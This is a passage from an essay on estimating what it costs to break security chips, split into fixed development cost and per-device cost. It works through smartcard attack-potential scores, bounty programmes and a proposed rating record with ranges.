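Laboratories are better placed to measure c, but ENISA notes that evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out in full. A laboratory could measure c directly by giving the attack script and a batch of new chips to a second team. Suppose that team attacks 20 chips at $10,000 an attempt and destroys four of them, each worth $30,000. The average attempt costs $16,000, including destroyed chips, and 80% succeed, so c is $20,000.

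That figure is uncertain because four losses in 20 are consistent with a true loss rate of anywhere from about 6% to 44%, which puts c between about $12,000 and $41,000. A trial of 200 chips with 40 losses would narrow the range to about $17,000 to $24,000, but it would destroy $1.2 million worth of chips.

### Adding up the bill

A cost build-up lists the people, tools and samples an attack needs and prices each one. Anagnostopoulos (2021) does this for smartcards in *The role of cost in the integration of security features*, a student essay from 2013–14, written while Anagnostopoulos worked for a smartcard chipmaker. The essay puts a specialist's salary at about €45,000 a year. Equipment prices range from €30,000 for a laser cutter to €730,000 for the most expensive microscopes, and a complete laboratory costs millions. Anagnostopoulos estimates that a hardware attack may cost between hundreds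 of thousands and several million euros to develop.

The equipment for EUCLEAK cost less than that, and the whole attack may have too. Roche's basic measuring equipment cost about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he was confident the cheaper one would have been enough. If one specialist worked full time for two years at €45,000 a year, F would be about €100,000. At the commercial rate of $25,000 a month assumed in the iPhone example, the labour alone would cost $600,000. As with the attacks on server processors, labour accounts for most of F.

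The marginal cost was much lower. Roche needed a few minutes of measurements on each device, then about 24 hours of computing. He thought more engineering work could reduce the computing to less than an hour.

A build-up overestimates F if the analyst prices a well-equipped laboratory when second-hand tools would do, and underestimates F if the analyst prices only the steps that worked. *Code Polymorphism Meets Code Encryption* (2023) points out that most research on attacks that measure a device's physical signals assumes full knowledge and control of the target. In one attack on a digital lock, extracting the key took only 150 observations, but the researchers first had to extract the firmware and study it in detail. An analyst who prices only the observations has estimated something close to c and left out most of F.

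### Rewards and markets

A manufacturer that offers a reward for flaws doesn't need to know the attacker's costs. In 2000 Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram proposed treating vulnerabilities like pollution, with a market in tradable credits. Schechter's 2002 paper proposed using a market price to measure the cost to break. If a manufacturer offers $50,000 for a new flaw and nobody claims the reward, finding one probably costs more than $50,000.

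This inference is weak if the offer is short or few capable people try. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes how the company offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from its RP2350 chip within a month. Nobody succeeded. The company then doubled the prize, extended the deadline to the end of the year and received four valid entries, so the first result showed very little about the chip's strength. Because the prize and the deadline changed together, we can't tell which mattered more.

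An unclaimed reward may be too small. A contestant motivated only by money should spend no more than $5,000 for a 25% chance of winning $20,000. A criminal who could earn $1 million from the same break has no reason to hand it over for $20,000. A claimed reward doesn't set a firm upper limit on F either, because researchers also work for reputation and may spend more than they win.

Organisers can learn more by asking for partial results. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* offered a reward for breaking the chip's encryption software. The company later made the task easier, extended the deadline and invited contestants who had found an information leak to get in touch even without a complete attack. Such reports can show that F is falling before anyone has a working attack.

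An organiser could learn about c by publishing a known attack and paying contestants a fixed sum for each new chip they open with it, then lowering the payment until they stop. A prize for the first break provides no information about c.

### The cheapest of ten teams

Laboratory tests and build-ups usually describe one team or a typical team, but the chip is broken once any team succeeds. Suppose the median cost among capable teams is $5 million. Half of them, by definition, need no more than that. If ten independent teams try,

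chance that at least one needs no more than the median = 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

The typical team's cost therefore overstates the chip's security. The cheapest of ten teams will usually be near the 7th percentile, and its cost falls further below the median when costs vary more widely. If the median is $5 million, one team in six needs no more than a third of that, and costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the cheapest of the ten will typically need about $900,000.

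Ten teams that read the same papers and use the same tools are not fully independent. If they are only as varied as three independent teams, the chance that at least one needs no more than the median falls only to 87.5%.

An investor who can't tell in advance which team will succeed should include the cost of the teams that fail, as in the earlier example of 100 teams and five successes. A customer who wants to know whether the chip will survive attacks by ten teams should instead look at the team with the lowest cost.

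An evaluator also has to estimate the cost of the cheapest route into the chip, which may not be the most sophisticated one. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. Breier and Hou recommend looking for an easier path to the same result, such as an open debug port, before paying for specialist tests.

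### The smartcard attack-potential table

Smartcard evaluators work under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Its general method scores an attack as a whole, but ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), now in version 2, scores identification and exploitation separately, because smartcard users need to know what an attack will cost once somebody has published the script.

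Thiebeauld (2015) gives a worked example with the same point values, in which an attacker extracts an encryption key from a security chip by statistically analyzing measurements. The last two columns show the example's score.

| Factor | Identification points | Exploitation points | Example: identification | Example: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (under an hour) to 6 (over four months) | 0 to 10 | 3 (under a month) | 3 (under a day) |
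| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 7 (several kinds of expert) | 0 to 6 | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the chip | 0 (public) to 9 (known to a few individuals) | 0 to 5 | 6 (critical) | 0 (public) |
| Access to samples | 0 (fewer than 10) to 3 (over 100) | 0 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (none) to 7 (several custom or very expensive tools) | 0 to 8 | 3 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Open samples | 0 (public or not needed) to 9 (never leave the manufacturer) | None | Not scored | None |
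| Total | | | 17 | 9 |

The evaluator adds the two totals, which gives 26 in this example. A chip is rated "basic" from 16 points, "enhanced-basic" from 21, "moderate" from 25 and "high" from 31, so this one is moderate. But 6 of its points depend on the manufacturer keeping design information secret. If that information leaked, the score would fall to 20 and the rating to basic.

You can't recover F and c from the table, because each category covers a wide range of values. A five-month search and a two-year search both get 6 points for time. An attack that takes one second per device and one that takes 59 minutes both get zero points for exploitation time, but on 10,000 devices the first would take less than three hours and the second more than a year of continuous work.

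Scores also depend on when the evaluator assigns them. Certification bodies can set a date after which the time and expertise needed to develop a particular type of attack no longer earn points. This is sensible, since later attackers don't have to invent the attack again, but it means two identical chips can get different scores in different years.

ENISA considers the number of devices only when estimating how many samples an attacker could plausibly obtain. If the manufacturer makes 20,000 units, an attack becomes impractical once it needs about 1,025 samples for identification or 248 for exploitation, and the chip gets a high rating. This helps identify attacks that destroy many chips, but it doesn't show what attacking a fleet would cost.

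### What one total hides

The explicit instruction to add the two phases dates from December 2007, according to the document history in Common Criteria (2013). ENISA adds them because together they make up the complete attack. The sum fits an attacker who breaks one device, but an attacker who breaks 10,000 goes through identification once and exploitation 10,000 times.

Two invented attacks show the problem. Developing the first takes an expert more than a month with specialised equipment and critical design information, which scores 19 points. A layman can then repeat it in under an hour with standard equipment, which adds 2 points. Developing the second takes an expert less than a week with specialised equipment and only public information, which scores 10 points. Each repetition then takes an expert up to a day with the same type of equipment, which adds 11 points. Both attacks score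 21, so both chips are rated enhanced-basic, even though the first attack suits someone who wants to break into thousands of devices and the second suits someone who wants to break into one.

Dollar figures make the difference clearer. Suppose chip A has a fixed cost of $9 million and a marginal cost of $100, while chip B has a fixed cost of $1 million and a marginal cost of $20,000, the figure from the 20-chip trial.

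| Devices broken | Total cost, chip A | Total cost, chip B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 100 | $9.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 402 | $9.04 million | $9.04 million |
| 1,000 | $9.1 million | $21 million |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $201 million |

The costs are equal where the extra $8 million of fixed cost on chip A matches the extra $19,900 per device on chip B:

$8 million / $19,900 ≈ 402 devices

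Up to that number of chips, chip B is cheaper to break than chip A, and beyond it chip A is cheaper. A test that stops at the first break would rate A about nine times as strong as B. But for an attacker who needs to break 10,000 chips, B is about 20 times as expensive to break as A. A bank protecting one valuable key should therefore prefer A, while a regulator worried about large unlicensed fleets should prefer B.

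The payment-card industry deals with part of this problem by setting two thresholds for its terminals. The second applies to exploitation, so a device can't pass just because an attack is hard to find. The consulting firm Grant Thornton gives the thresholds as 26 and 13 points for one class of card reader and 20 and 10 for other devices. These figures come from version 5 of the standard, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PTS POI v7.0* announces a later edition.

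The car industry's main cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, has the opposite problem because it doesn't separate the phases. It lets manufacturers choose how to rate an attack and gives three example methods. Breier and Hou show that two of them rate every attack requiring physical access as having very low feasibility, however weak the component. The third uses points, which depend on whether someone has already published the attack. For example, one way of disturbing a component's start-up check scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first attacker but 11 (high feasibility) for a follower with the published method. Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower, unless evidence shows that each new unit requires the full research again. Cars may stay in use for well over a decade, so followers have plenty of time to repeat a published attack.

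### A rating record

A rating that reports F and c separately needs several entries instead of one score. The table shows what a record for chip B might contain. The range for c comes from the 20-chip trial, and the other entries are further assumptions.

| Entry | Example for chip B | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $0.5 million to $3 million, central estimate $1 million | Inference from the cost models |
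| Marginal cost | $12,000 to $41,000, central estimate $20,000 | Inference from the cost models |
| Time to first break | 6 to 18 months | Existing smartcard table |
| Time per device | Two days on one workstation per attempt | Existing smartcard table |
| Devices lost | 20% of attempts, plausible range 6% to 44% | Existing table counts samples; the loss rate is an inference |
| Total cost for 1 device | $0.5 million to $3 million | Inference from F + cn |
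| Total cost for 100 devices | $1.7 million to $7.1 million | Inference from F + cn |
| Total cost for 10,000 devices | $120 million to $413 million | Inference from F + cn |
| Assumed attacker | Owns the chips, rents laboratory time, has no secret design documents and needs the chips to keep working | Existing table, with access and purpose added |
| Evidence | Fixed cost from a build-up, marginal cost from a trial on 20 production chips | Proposal by Breier and Hou |
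| Date and expiry | December 2026, valid for one year or until someone publishes a relevant attack | Reopening after a published attack comes from Breier and Hou; the one-year limit is an inference |

The entries on devices and time show limits that are not visible from the cost alone. To get 10,000 working chips at a 20% loss rate, an attacker has to make 12,500 attempts, which destroy 2,500 chips. If each attempt takes two days, 50 workstations would need 500 days. If the true loss rate is 44%, the attacker destroys nearly 7,900 chips and may be unable to replace them.

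The entry for the assumed attacker should describe access and purpose as well as budget. A label such as "Class I" is too vague because, as Anderson observes, poorly funded attackers rent expensive equipment. Breier and Hou instead distinguish a car's owner, a workshop, a thief with brief access, an analyst with a spare part, and a remote attacker. An AI chip's owner resembles the car's owner, and has unlimited time and can buy more samples.

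Breier and Hou also propose rules for evidence. An evaluator's summary may be enough for less serious attacks, but a manufacturer should provide test results on production-like hardware when a break would have major consequences and could spread to other units or defeat a basic protection. A description of the chip's defences doesn't improve the rating, because it doesn't show how strong they are. Until the evidence exists, the rating assumes no special resistance. The equivalent in a cost record would be the cost of the cheapest comparable attack on an unprotected chip. These rules are a research proposal, and existing standards don't require them.

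An expiry date matters more for some chips than others. If new AI tools halve F, the cost of breaking 10,000 units of chip A falls from $10 million to $5.5 million. For chip B it falls only from $201 million to $200.5 million. A's rating should therefore expire sooner, at least for customers concerned about large fleets. B's rating would become outdated quickly if someone found a cheaper way to repeat the attack.

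The record doesn't include a pass mark, because the right mark depends on what the attacker would gain and on the price of the alternatives. A regulator can adjust the pass mark as chip prices change without retesting the chip.

### Can the estimates be precise enough?

A figure such as $201 million combines the results of a 20-chip trial with an informed guess about F, but it looks like a measurement. Critics can fairly say that readers are likely to trust it more than a broad label such as "moderate".

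Evaluators can address much of this objection by using ranges, because many decisions don't need precise estimates. Suppose chip A's fixed cost is between $4 million and $20 million and its marginal cost is between $50 and $300. Breaking 10,000 devices then costs between $4.5 million and $23 million, compared with $120 million to $413 million for chip B, so B is clearly stronger against that attacker. The ranges for a single device don't overlap either, but there A is stronger. At 400 devices, the ranges are about $4 million to $20 million for A and $5 million to $19 million for B. Because these overlap almost completely, the evaluator should decline to rank the chips.

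Broad categories can mislead too. In Breier and Hou's analysis, the start-up attack can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker's prior knowledge and level of access. The United States government's scheme for cryptographic modules originally had four levels, and *Tamper Resistance* describes a "huge gap" between levels 3 and 4. Experts could often easily attack devices certified at level 3, but buyers could not use the rating to tell two such devices apart.

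Ranges are useful only if they are wide enough to include the actual cost of an attack. A certification body could check this by comparing old records with later breaks. If attackers often succeed for less than the bottom of the range, the estimates are too high.

### Would published figures help attackers?

An attacker choosing between chips could use the records to find the cheapest target. Attackers do read such documents. The Titan researchers used certification reports to find similar products, although those reports didn't contain attack costs.

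A published break can also remove an attacker's doubt that a chip can be broken. The attacker who gave up after 14 months in the earlier search example would have had reason to continue if they had read that a laboratory had already broken the chip. This danger is greatest for flaws that nobody can patch.

Keeping every figure secret would also do harm, because customers would go on buying weak chips and manufacturers would have less reason to improve them. A certification body could publish total costs in broad bands and show the evidence only to regulators and large buyers. It could also delay publishing the record until the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. If no fix is possible, it may have to withhold whether F comes from a successful attack or only from a build-up. The public rating would then be less informative, but that seems acceptable for a chip already in wide use.

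### Designing to the test

Manufacturers will try to improve whatever the rating measures. Under the smartcard table, lengthening each repetition of an attack from 50 minutes to 70 adds only 40% to the attacker's work but earns three extra points, which could raise a chip from 28 to 31 and into the top band. A record in hours and dollars would show the 40% increase, so manufacturers would gain less from just crossing a threshold.

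Designing to a test does no harm if the test measures the right thing. A manufacturer that wants a better figure for 10,000 devices has to make the attack slower, more expensive or more destructive to repeat, which is what a regulator concerned with large fleets wants. But if the laboratory always tries the same methods, the manufacturer can block those and leave a cheaper attack open. This may have happened, without any intent, in the 80 evaluations that missed Roche's flaw.

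Certification bodies could reduce this risk by varying the methods, choosing the laboratory themselves and offering a public reward alongside the evaluation. They should pay the reward for any method that works, including ones the laboratory has no equipment to test. If a contestant spends $50,000 on a successful attack that the evaluators didn't try, the low end of F should fall to $50,000, even if the laboratory's attack cost $1 million.
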